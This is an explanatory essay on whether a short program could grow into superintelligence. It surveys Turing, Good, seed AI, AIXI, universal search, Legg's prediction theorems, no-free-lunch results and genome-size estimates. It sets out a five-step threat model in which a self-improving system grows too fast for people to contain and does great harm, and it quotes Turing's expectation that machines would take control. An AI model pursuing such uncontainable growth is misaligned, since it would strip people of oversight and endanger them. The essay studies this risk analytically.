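# Could a Compact Core Algorithm Grow into Superintelligence? The Evidence, and a Comparison with Other Unlikely Catastrophes

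## What the core-algorithm claim says

The core-algorithm claim is that a short computer program could grow into an intelligence far beyond any human's. On this view, the hard part is finding the program. Once it runs, it learns from the world or rewrites its own code, and it becomes more capable with little further help from programmers. Michael Nielsen takes up the underlying question in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks. He points out that only a foolish optimist in the sixteenth century would have expected one set of principles to cover the stars, the planets and the comets, but Newton's theory of gravitation later covered them all and the tides as well. He also grants that intelligence may rest on many separate mechanisms, which evolution produced under different pressures, in which case no simple algorithm for it exists.

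The claim worries some people because a program short enough for one person to write could appear almost anywhere, with little warning. That worry combines several assertions, and separating them requires precise wording.

### The terms

A *core algorithm* is a single procedure for learning or problem-solving that would produce broad intelligence. It is *compact* if its complete description is short. Length is measured in bits, each of which records one yes-or-no choice, and includes the program but not any data it takes in later.

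The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to specify it. A million repetitions of the digit 7 have a tiny description length, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. An object's *Kolmogorov complexity* is its smallest possible description length.

Compactness is a weaker property than it sounds because it doesn't count the data. A program a few pages long is still compact if it needs a huge amount of text and thousands of processors to do anything clever. A short program can also be hard to predict. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) described a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict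 the next one.

*Superintelligence* means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. A *seed AI* is an initial AI system that can improve itself, or its successors, with little further human work. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which the system's gains in ability help it make further gains. Under these definitions, a seed AI need not be compact; it could be an enormous program that took a thousand engineers a decade to build. It is also possible that a compact learner would never change its own code.

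### Growing by learning and growing by rewriting

Turing's paper also contains an early version of the core-algorithm claim. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion bits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation, a test he called the imitation game. That was half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write that much by hand.

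As a shortcut, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped the mechanism was small but did not estimate its size. He also allowed for a larger child machine that starts with a complete system of logical inference.

On the *learning reading* of the core-algorithm claim, a short program grows by absorbing data while its own code stays the same. Turing noted that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because its rules of operation describe everything it will ever do, whatever happens to it, which seems to leave nothing for learning to change. He answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning changes a lesser set of rules that hold only temporarily.

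The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. His argument doesn't depend on the length of the program, and he thought the machine would probably need "ultraparallel" hardware that does a vast number of operations at once.

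Other early researchers had similar ideas. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces Good's explosion back to a 1959 paper. It also quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and at some stage to take control. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy 2015) quotes two more versions, both published in 1966. The mathematician John von Neumann supposed that there was a critical level of complexity, below which machines that build other machines produce worse and worse ones, and above which the process can become explosive. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

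The term "seed AI" came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. He claimed to have coined it in a mailing-list message of November 1999, though reference works tend to associate it with his writings of about 2001, such as *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In the 1999 message, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. The *rewriting reading* of the core-algorithm claim adds the assumption that the first version is short.

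There is no sharp line between the two readings. A program that learns well enough may learn to program, and then it can modify itself. *Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 message on the SL4 mailing list, described the reverse order: once the AI had rewritten itself into its own machine code, the remaining human work would look more like teaching than programming, which is close to where Turing began. Still, people who wanted to build such systems were familiar with the distinction. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted on a mailing list, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel treated self-modification like that of the human brain, where the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed, as a qualitatively separate kind.

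The two readings can fail for different reasons. A learner with fixed code can run short of data or computing power, or reach the limit of what its procedure can learn, while a system that rewrites its own code can run out of improvements to make. Yampolskiy's example is a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains stop. Yampolskiy therefore reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at improving itself. Buying more memory or a faster processor doesn't qualify, but engineering a new kind of memory would.

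### Minsky, Papert, and Lenat and Feigenbaum

The best-known denial of a core algorithm is in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). He asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He argued that intelligence gets its power from many different imperfect methods, some evolved and some learned, so that when one fails another can take over.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who co-wrote an influential study of simple neural networks with Minsky, expected AI researchers to give up the search for universal mechanisms. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he argued that the builders of rule-based programs and the builders of neural networks made the same category error when they supposed that a mechanism common to all thinking would explain and unify all thinking. He pointed out that a biologist can't work out how a tiger looks from knowing how life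 began in the primeval soup.

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) drew on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, to argue that a system performs well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. They also held that people share perhaps a few million facts about the world, and that conversing in ordinary language requires most of them. Their main example of an expert system was Dendral, which works out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, spatial constraints alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures, and successive layers of chemical knowledge cut these to one.

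These critics objected to different claims. Minsky denied that a single principle lies behind intelligence, but twenty years earlier he had expected self-improving programs to change the world, so a person can doubt a compact core without doubting an intelligence explosion. Lenat and Feigenbaum nearly accepted the core. They proposed that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure, because the known methods of reasoning are good enough, but they denied that such a core amounts to much until someone fills it with knowledge. Since data doesn't count towards the size of the core, a person could accept everything they wrote and still believe in a compact core algorithm. Papert objected to the inference that a shared mechanism explains everything built on it.

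### The five steps to a catastrophe

For a compact program to cause a catastrophe in the way that people fear, five things have to be true.

1. A suitable short program exists.
2. It runs on hardware that someone can obtain.
3. Someone can find it.
4. It grows from weak to superhuman with little further human work.
5. It does so too fast or too unexpectedly for people to contain it, and it does great harm.

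The probability that every step holds is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, and so on. To use made-up numbers, someone who gives each step 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 33% for the catastrophe, and someone who gives each step 60% gets 8%. Leaving out that assumption can make the answer too low. For example, someone who estimates the chance of finding the program without assuming that it exists counts the doubt about its existence twice. The list also describes only one route to catastrophe. A sprawling system that many teams built over decades could become dangerous even if step 1 were false.

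Evidence for a later step can support an earlier one. For example, if someone had a working program, that would establish the first three steps at once. But proving one step doesn't prove the next.

An algorithm can exist in theory without being able to run on real hardware. Yampolskiy describes a method of self-improvement that considers every possible string of source code up to some size and selects one that it can prove to be better. The method is short, and in theory it finds a superior program if there is one. No real computer could carry it out, because the number of strings doubles with every added bit, and there are about $10^{301}$ strings of just 1,000 bits. Success on a tiny problem also doesn't show that an algorithm will work on larger ones. Papert cited a neural network that took 2,232 training cycles to learn whether two binary digits differ, a task with four possible inputs,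 and complained that nobody had shown by analysis that such networks would keep their performance at a realistic size.

Even if the right 1,000-bit program could run on a laptop, someone would still have to find it among $10^{301}$ candidates, which is too many to search by blind trial. Turing planned a guided search, in which the experimenter builds a child machine, teaches it, sees how well it learns and tries a variation. He hoped to beat natural selection because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Half a century later, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall was less optimistic. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) accepted that the missing program might be comparatively small, but writing it seemed to him to require a level of cleverness that no one had yet reached.

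Finding the program leaves open how far it will grow. Hall points out that if humans can build an AI equal to a human, then that AI can presumably build another equal to itself, and no unlimited climb follows from this. Turing had an image for what more it would take. Most minds, he suggested, are like an atomic pile below critical size: an idea that enters one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement. Say that a first improvement adds an amount $g$ to a system's ability, and that each improvement makes possible another one $r$ times as large. For $r$ below 1 the total gain is

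$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ the system ends up with twice its first gain, and with $r = 0.9$ it ends up with ten times. The sum grows without limit only when $r$ is 1 or more. Yampolskiy's compiler, which gains 20% and then 3%, has an $r$ of about 0.15. A real system's $r$ would presumably change from one generation to the next, and much of the dispute about step 4 is over whether it would stay high for long enough. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers derives superintelligence from a chain of slightly better successors, and that Chalmers explicitly assumes a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next system. All of this concerns the rewriting reading. A learner with fixed code has no such $r$, and its prospects depend on how much ability it gains from each further batch of data and computing.

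A system's speed is a separate question from how far it can improve. Hall offers the scientific community as an example of a learner with no apparent upper bound, but science has improved over centuries, in public view. Conversely, a system could become much faster without redesigning itself. Hall calculated from the trend in chip performance that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software, unimproved, would run a thousand times faster at the same cost, fast enough to read a book in a second. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length, mainly over whether growth would be sudden or gradual.

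The claim that a superintelligence would cause harm also needs its own argument. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In November 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worrying about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis, since the whole point of the project was to reach greater-than-human intelligence. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, an analysis of the design features needed to make such a system benevolent.

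## Mathematical results on short, general learning programs

Step 1 of the catastrophe argument, that a suitable short program exists, is almost trivial if running time doesn't matter. Researchers have written down short definitions of ideal learning that no computer can run, and short programs that a computer could start but never finish. Whether one program can be short, general and fast is a harder question, and the known theorems leave it mostly open.

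### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a general method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains it with a computer that runs a program chosen by coin flips. Each extra bit halves the chance that a particular program comes up, so a program of $l$ bits has probability $2^{-l}$. The probability that the computer's output starts with the string $x$ is then

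$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $l(p)$ is the length of that program.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by keeping every program that has reproduced the data so far and adding up the weights of the programs that predict each continuation. Suppose only two programs are left, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 13 bits that continues with 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. In reality infinitely many programs fit any data, but the shortest ones dominate the sum, $M(x)$, which is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$.

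Solomonoff induction also learns from little data. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, on any sequence a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions the method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program (the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity). If that program is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff induction makes at most something like a thousand mistakes, however long the sequence is.

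No computer can carry this out. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually print another symbol. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason. Someone who compresses a file can keep finding shorter descriptions of it, but no general method can confirm that the latest one is the shortest.

Solomonoff induction only predicts. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent called AIXI, which repeatedly acts on its surroundings and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.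 He noted that many AI researchers think intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas. He disagreed in theory, because AIXI is simple and seems to serve every need, but he partly agreed in practice. He thought a designer should supply special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them, to keep the computing manageable.

One of Hutter's examples shows how much AIXI gains from unlimited computing time. RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely slow. AIXI would need very little information to learn how to break the code, because the rule is short: find the two primes, then decrypt. A real computer could store the same rule and still be unable to read the message, because finding the primes would take too long.

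Both definitions also depend on the programming language used to measure length. For Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction, this matters only up to a constant, because a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one language to another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the choice of language affects predictions only for short sequences, and that giving the predictor existing scientific knowledge first removes most of the problem.

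AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter constructed a language in which AIXI starts out strongly believing that it must follow some fixed policy. It expects the world to behave normally while it follows the policy, but expects zero reward forever after a single deviation. AIXI never tests this belief unless it already expects the policy to earn almost nothing. Since the policy can be any computable one, AIXI can end up imitating a very stupid agent. Extra exploration can reduce the problem. Still, a one-line definition and unlimited computing power don't guarantee that AIXI will act intelligently, because its intelligence depends partly on a good choice of language.

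### Universal search and its running time

Universal search, devised by the mathematician Leonid Levin, is a short procedure that tries to solve a problem by running every possible program in parallel. If you have two methods for solving a problem and don't know which is faster, you can run both at half speed and stop when either one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone. Levin's search extends the idea to all programs. It gives a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the computing time, checks each output, and stops at the first correct answer.

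Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the cost. If a program of $k$ bits finds the answer, and running it and checking its result take time $t$, then the search takes at most

$$T = 2^{k}\,t.$$

A version that runs the programs one after another, in rounds that double in length, takes up to twice as long. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes this version and attributes the method's limited practical use to the huge factor.

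If a program of $k = 1{,}000$ bits (125 bytes) solves the problem in one second, the bound on the search is $2^{1000}$ seconds, or about $10^{301}$. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. A computer a trillion times faster would reduce the bound to about $10^{289}$ seconds.

The calculation can also start from the available computing power. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, about the speed of a leading scientific supercomputer, performs about $3 \times 10^{25}$ steps in a year. If the solution takes a billion steps to run and check, a year is long enough for a search that takes about $3 \times 10^{16}$ times as many steps. That covers programs of up to 54 bits, which is less than seven characters of text. Doubling the machine's speed adds one bit to this limit, and making it a thousand times faster adds ten.

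Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, such as multiplying the factors to check a factorisation. No one has a quick test for whether a program will grow into a superintelligence. Hutter lists reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, among the problems that do not fit the required form. His own 2002 algorithm avoids this check by searching for proofs that a program solves the problem. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus a fixed delay for finding the proof. That delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits it again exceeds $10^{301}$ steps.

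Hutter built a runnable relative of AIXI along similar lines, called AIXI*tl*. The user sets a maximum program length $l$ and a maximum time $t$ per action. AIXI*tl* then does the following:

1. It goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps each program that provably never overstates the reward it will earn.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than $l$.
3. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs for time $t$ and follows the one that claims the highest reward.

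Hutter compared programs by the rewards they can justify, and by that measure AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within those limits. Its code grows only with the logarithm of the limits, so raising $l$ from a thousand bits to a million adds only the few bits needed to write the larger number. The time per action is proportional to $2^l t$. Hutter concluded that if the problems of AI have any computable solution, this algorithm is, roughly speaking, one.

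This is why step 1 is so easy to grant. Haggstrom (2015) describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, who imagined a Library of Turing that contains every program up to some enormous length. Husfeldt accepted that the brain is probably far from the best arrangement of matter for producing intelligence, and that a mind depends on how it functions, not what it is made of. He concluded that some program in the library far surpasses human intelligence. That program might be gigantic, so the thought experiment alone doesn't show that a compact core exists. But if the program meets Hutter's conditions on proof, AIXI*tl* is a compact substitute that takes $2^l$ times as long, so steps 1 and 2 have to be judged together.

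People have made universal search more useful by giving up some of its generality. Hutter credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which use a carefully chosen programming language, a sequence of gradually harder problems, and pieces of earlier solutions. Choosing the language well and reusing solved subproblems both lower $k$ by adding knowledge that the bare search didn't have.

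### Legg's theorems on prediction

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in 2006 whether a program that computers can run could be as simple and as general as Solomonoff's method. His paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, allows the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counts it as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late that happens.

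Even so, every predictor fails completely on some sequence. To construct the sequence, ask the predictor for its next guess, write down the opposite bit, and repeat. Here is the procedure applied to a predictor that always repeats the last bit and that guesses 0 when it has seen nothing:

| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit written |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
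| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010..., which is an easy pattern to continue, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. A predictor that copies the bit from two places back gets 101010... right. But if it guesses 0 for the first two bits, the same construction produces 11001100..., and it gets every bit of that wrong. The construction defeats a cleverer predictor too, with a different sequence. Guessing at random or giving probabilities doesn't help either, because the construction can write whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability.

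The program that generates the bad sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its output. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Legg's Theorem 4.3 follows from this. Suppose that a predictor $p$ learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to $n$. It fails on its own bad sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above $n$. Since the predictor is almost as complex as the sequence,

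$$K(p) > n - c$$

for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

The theorem concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A short program can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition will eventually predict an endlessly repeated block of a million random bits, because it gets the block from the data. A predictor for all sequences of complexity up to a million bits must be about a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, which is also small by the standards of ordinary software.

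Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. His example stores a single number, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that generate endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel, waits until the stored number of them have printed enough symbols, and predicts from one that matches the data. The stored number contains no facts about physics or language, and the predictor cannot work it out from the sequence it is given.

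Hutter raised a similar possibility about people. Evolution performed an enormous amount of computation, and human genes might store results that no short program could recompute in a reasonable time. In that case, he wrote, intelligence could be complicated after all, and a cleverly designed short algorithm might evolve towards it too slowly. He didn't show that human genes store such results.

Lemma 6.2 of Legg's paper shows that one fixed, short program can learn to predict every binary sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, for all but finitely many $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the program runs every program of length $n$ or less for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. It keeps those that output the $n$ bits followed by at least one more, takes the first of these in a fixed order, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. It eventually settles on a program that predicts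 every later bit correctly. People who cite Legg's paper against a compact core often overlook this lemma.

This covers almost any sequence that anyone could hope to compute. By the 300th symbol the limit is $2^{300}$ steps, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Legg remarks that an even faster-growing limit, such as $2^{2^n}$, would also work, and that the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. The lemma is consistent with the theorem because the short program is so slow. There is a sequence that the program fails to predict, but generating each next bit of it requires running the program, which takes more than $2^n$ steps, so the lemma does not cover that sequence.

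There are about $2^{n+1}$ programs of length $n$ or less, and each of them runs for $2^{n+1}$ steps, so a single prediction takes about $2^{2n+2}$ steps. The cost rises quickly:

| Bits seen | Steps for the next prediction | Time at $10^{18}$ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2^{42} \approx 4 \times 10^{12}$ | a few millionths of a second |
| 30 | $2^{62} \approx 5 \times 10^{18}$ | about 5 seconds |
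| 100 | $2^{202} \approx 6 \times 10^{60}$ | about $2 \times 10^{35}$ years |

One hundred bits is less than thirteen characters of text, and each further bit multiplies the cost by four.

A practical learner has to be fast, and for any fast learner there is a sequence that it mispredicts and that is also fast to generate. Legg points out that his argument still holds when the measure of complexity includes running time, as long as flipping a bit adds little to that measure. A more general learner therefore needs a longer program or more running time. However, the program that generates the mispredicted sequence works by running a copy of the learner and outputting the opposite of each prediction. An opponent who had the learner's code could do that, but there is no obvious reason why the weather or the structure of proteins would follow such a sequence. The argument also applies to a human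 forecaster, if a computer could in principle simulate one, so it can't show that machines will never predict better than people.

Legg's last result, Theorem 7.1, shows that for any consistent formal system that can express such statements, there is a number $m$ such that the system cannot prove, for any $n$ greater than $m$, that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. Legg put $m$ at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of the system and the programming language. The reason is that a short program could search all possible proofs in the system and print the first predictor proved to have this ability. The search program needs only the rules of the system and the number $n$, and writing down even a million takes just 20 bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor it printed. But Theorem 4.3 requires such a predictor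 to be complex, so for large $n$ the search can never succeed.

Legg concluded that people can't discover extremely powerful predictors through mathematics and that building them must at some point become mainly experimental. This makes step 3 harder for a lone theorist, but an experimenter can find a program that works without proving how powerful it is. The theorem also applies only to learning every sequence up to the stated complexity. Researchers can still prove that a program is good at a narrower class of problems, or measure how well it does.

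These theorems rule out a short program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but they allow one that learns practically anything computable given an infeasible amount of time. They don't settle whether a short program could learn the regularities of our world in a feasible time, as the core-algorithm claim requires.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases, averaged over all possible problems. For questions with two possible answers, the average is 50%, the same as guessing. This theorem seems to rule out general learning.

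For example, suppose each of four mushrooms is either edible or poisonous, and a learner has seen the labels of three. There are sixteen ways to label all four. Whatever the first three labels are, exactly two of the sixteen fit them, one with the fourth mushroom edible and one with it poisonous. If all sixteen are equally likely, seeing the first three labels doesn't help the learner predict the fourth.

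Wolpert's result depends on giving equal weight to every possible problem, which is equivalent to choosing the labels by coin toss. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems are nothing like this. At most about one in 500,000 strings of coin tosses has a description that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. They also proved their own version of the theorem, in which no model of limited size does appreciably better than chance on a large enough set of random labels. Learning fails in that case because the labels have no pattern, but a data set that can be compressed has one.

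They then tested whether real data can be compressed. They trained neural networks to predict a data set's labels and used the predictions to encode those labels in fewer bits. They also counted the bits needed for the network and the decoding program, since a network could otherwise memorise the answers. The total was well below the size of the raw labels for most of the tables they tried and for two standard collections of small images. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the image labels were drawn uniformly at random.

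A second experiment tested whether different subjects share some structure. The researchers took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The pictures had no meaningful spatial layout, so the networks' specialised design should have been useless. The networks still learned the correct labels well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error, and these limits explained most of their performance on new cases. Language models also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even when the models had random settings and had not been trained on any text.

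These results support the idea of a general learner that prefers simple explanations, as Solomonoff's method does in ideal form. They don't show that such a learner would become superintelligent. Predicting airline delays better than chance takes far less ability than outperforming scientists, and a shared preference for simplicity might be only a small part of what difficult problems require.

Goldblum and colleagues also argue against the weaker claim that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method. A single program can contain many methods and choose whichever does best on data held back for testing. A method might look good by luck, but a standard formula in their paper limits this risk. With 1,000 methods and 10,000 test cases, the chosen method's true error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 2.2 percentage points above its measured rate. This margin grows very slowly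 as the number of methods rises. Such a program might still be long, so the result supports generality more than compactness.

### Pinker and Aaronson on a "wonder algorithm"

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the idea of general intelligence itself. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, published Pinker's essay and his own reply on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that the goal has to come from outside the system, that a strategy that is clever under one set of basketball rules may be stupid under another, and that no physical system knows in advance all the laws of the world it is in. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there will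 be no "omnipotent superintelligence or wonder algorithm", only better and better gadgets.

This argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem and has a similar gap. Andrew Gauthier, a reader who commented on the debate, pointed out that Pinker had moved from strategies to the systems that produce them. One basketball player can learn to play under both sets of rules, to drive, and to look after a baby. The core-algorithm claim requires a general learner, but what it learns can differ for each task. Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever set out a normative model of general intelligence. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, offered AIXI as a fairly good one, though he granted that it is uncomputable and doesn't treat the agent as part of the world it acts in.

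Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain works by computation, simulating Einstein's neurons would be enough, so such an AI is possible in principle and building one would be an engineering problem.

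Pinker replied that speed alone achieves little. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes almost no difference. He argued that progress depends on searching the right small subset of theories and on experiments that can't be sped up. This is correct for universal search, since a thousandfold speed-up lets it reach programs that are only ten bits longer. Aaronson answered that he had proposed speeding up an AI that already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, not a blind search.

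The computer scientist Ernest Davis then imagined giving the same speed-up to a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. He thought a faster Einstein would have produced the great papers sooner, but doubted anyone could know how much more Einstein would have produced after them. Aaronson had already conceded that a thousand years of Einstein might add little to what the real Einstein achieved, though he considered this a radical view that would need an argument.

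In a second round the following month, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can list and would recognise, but which no single physiology could produce together. Aaronson replied that this had become a question about what is physically possible. He saw no reason to think that the human brain was near the physical limit, because the width of the birth canal and a tight supply of energy had limited its size, and it did not evolve for advanced mathematics.

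If thinking is a kind of computation, Aaronson makes the stronger case that something more capable than a human can exist. But his example, a neuron-by-neuron copy of Einstein, doesn't support a compact core, because the copy would be an enormous program containing the results of Einstein's growth and education. Pinker could accept that such a machine is possible and still deny that a short algorithm underlies it.

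### Why counting programs does not give a probability

Since the theorems leave the existence of a short and fast program open, it is tempting to estimate its probability by counting. There are about $2^{k+1}$ programs of up to $k$ bits. If a fraction $f$ of them would grow into a superintelligence on available hardware, the number that work is

$$N = 2^{k+1} f.$$

For $k = 1{,}000$ there are about $2 \times 10^{301}$ programs, but that doesn't guarantee that any of them works. That depends on $f$, which nobody knows. If $f$ is $10^{-200}$, about $2 \times 10^{101}$ of the programs work, and if $f$ is $10^{-400}$, the expected number is about $2 \times 10^{-99}$. Both values of $f$ look equally tiny to intuition. A sceptic can't settle the question by pointing out that nearly all programs are useless, because some could still work.

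Estimating $f$ requires knowing the length of the shortest working program, which is what the count was supposed to be used to find. In a language that ignores everything after a program's final instruction, one working program of 300 bits gives $2^{700}$ working programs of exactly 1,000 bits, because the other 700 bits can be anything. The fraction of 1,000-bit programs that work is then at least $2^{-300}$. If the shortest working program has 5,000 bits, that fraction is zero.

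Even a good estimate of the expected number of working programs could be far higher than the probability that at least one works, because programs that share a design tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if there is a 99% chance that no programs work and a 1% chance that a thousand do, the expected number is ten, but the chance that step 1 is true is only 1%.

Solomonoff's weights don't supply the missing probability either. The weight $2^{-k}$ is the chance that coin flips produce a particular $k$-bit program, not the chance that a $k$-bit program with some desired ability exists, and programmers don't write code at random. The weights also depend on the programming language. A designer can make any program one bit long by building it into the language as a single command, although this only moves the program's length into the definition of the language. A probability for step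 1 therefore needs evidence from outside the count, such as a working example whose description has a known length, which is why people turn to the human genome.

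## Evidence from genomes, brains and evolution

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical units of DNA. Each has one of four values, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes (MB). A fertilised egg with this genome can develop into someone who learns physics, so people often treat 750 MB as an upper limit on the description length of a human-level learner.

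### The genome calculation

Nielsen looked for a smaller figure by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits. No one knows how much of the difference concerns the brain, so he assumed half for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 MB.

| What the description covers | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A page of program code (50 lines of 40 characters) | 2 kilobytes |
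| Half the human-chimpanzee difference | 16 MB |
| The whole human genome | 750 MB |
| The brain's wiring, with ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections | 9 billion MB |

Half the difference is about half a billion times smaller than the wiring but would still fill about 8,000 pages of code. Nielsen compares it to 30 copies of the King James Bible. At the pace Turing gave for his own programming, sixty people would need about six years to write it.

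The 16 MB figure is hard to interpret because it describes a set of changes, not a whole brain. A small software update can greatly improve a program, but only if the old version is already installed. Nielsen granted that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in the DNA humans share with chimpanzees, though he guessed it doesn't. If it does, the size of the whole genome is the safer figure.

His count also leaves out the positions of the changes. About one base pair in 24 differs, and recording where the differences are could take up to 750 million more bits, which would raise the full difference from about 31 MB to about 125 MB. The true figure is lower because many of the differences come in long runs.

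Other considerations reduce the figure. Nielsen dates the split between the two lineages to 5 million years ago, or 250,000 generations of 20 years. If all 125 million bits were improvements to the brain, natural selection would have had to fix 500 of them per generation. Population geneticists attribute most of the difference between closely related species to random drift, so much of it probably does nothing for the brain. The whole genome is also repetitive, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

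Another objection is that the count ignores the machinery that reads the genome. An egg cell turns genes into proteins, which fold and stick together according to laws of chemistry that the genome doesn't encode. A description can look short because the machine that runs it already contains much of the necessary information, just as the Kolmogorov complexity of an object depends on the programming language used to describe it. Anyone growing a brain in a simulation would have to write out the chemistry as well. However, yeast cells use much of the same machinery and have no brains, so it probably contains little that is specific to intelligence. A programmer who wanted only the brain's method of learning could leave most of it out.

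Children also learn a great deal from other people. This doesn't make the core algorithm longer, because data doesn't count toward its length, but it does mean the genome describes a learner rather than an educated adult.

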